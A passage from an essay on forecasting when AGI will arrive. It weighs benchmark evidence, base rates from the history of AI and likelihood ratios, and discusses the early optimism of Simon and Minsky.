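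Benchmarks are also unreliable evidence. Leading ones often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, and researchers have found test questions from widely used ones in training data. Earlier generations also took impressive programs as signs that AGI was near. A 1982 Fortune article quoted by Muehlhauser called this the "first-step fallacy". The comparison deserves only some weight, because the older programs were narrow and today's are not.

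A more basic difficulty is that "far" includes AGI in 2040. A world ten years from AGI and a world fifteen years from it would probably look much alike in 2026, with capable but patchy systems, huge investment and excited forecasters. Suppose the evidence were good enough to prove that AGI would arrive by 2050, but did not favour any year before then over another. The chance of AGI by 2036 would still be below 50%, at 43% starting from an annual chance of 1/300 and 45% starting from 1/100.

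A higher ratio would require evidence that distinguishes 2035 from 2045, and evidence of skill alone can't do that. Evidence about acceleration might, but it is the hardest to check. Anthropic redacted the most important parts of METR's findings, and OpenAI's intern still works under human direction on tasks of a few days. Based on what the public could examine by the end of November 2026, a ratio of about 10 is easier to defend than one of 37. Someone inside one of the companies may have seen enough to justify a higher one.

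### The weight of the record

Premise 4 of the original argument, that forecasters have no better evidence than the record of past goals, is false as stated. Direct evidence about AI is a far better guide to whether AGI is decades or centuries away. In the example where direct evidence proves that AGI will come by 2050, choosing 1/100 instead of 1/300 changes the answer by only two percentage points.

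The record still matters somewhat because the actual evidence is less decisive than that. At a likelihood ratio of 10, a forecaster who starts from 2.6% ends at 21%, and one who starts from 10% ends at 53%, so the starting point is still worth arguing about. But a forecaster who starts from 10% has already allowed for growing computation and shouldn't count the new data centres again.

The founders' history also bears on who should judge the ratio. Simon and Marvin Minsky knew more about AI in 1961 than almost anyone, and they overrated what their programs showed. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who admitted that he was no expert on computers, listened to McCarthy and Minsky at a panel that year and asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser suspects that a newcomer who spent under fifteen hours on the field, mostly with the optimists, might have believed them, and that one who spent over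 forty would have sided with the doubters. Insiders have forecast much better since 2020, so the early mistakes are a reason to lower their estimates slightly rather than discard them.

Some observations would justify giving the record of past goals almost no weight. Sarma and colleagues propose two that should trigger abandoning the assumptions behind long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. The first could conceivably happen twenty years before AGI, since programming is the work AI does best, but it is much less likely that both would happen that early.
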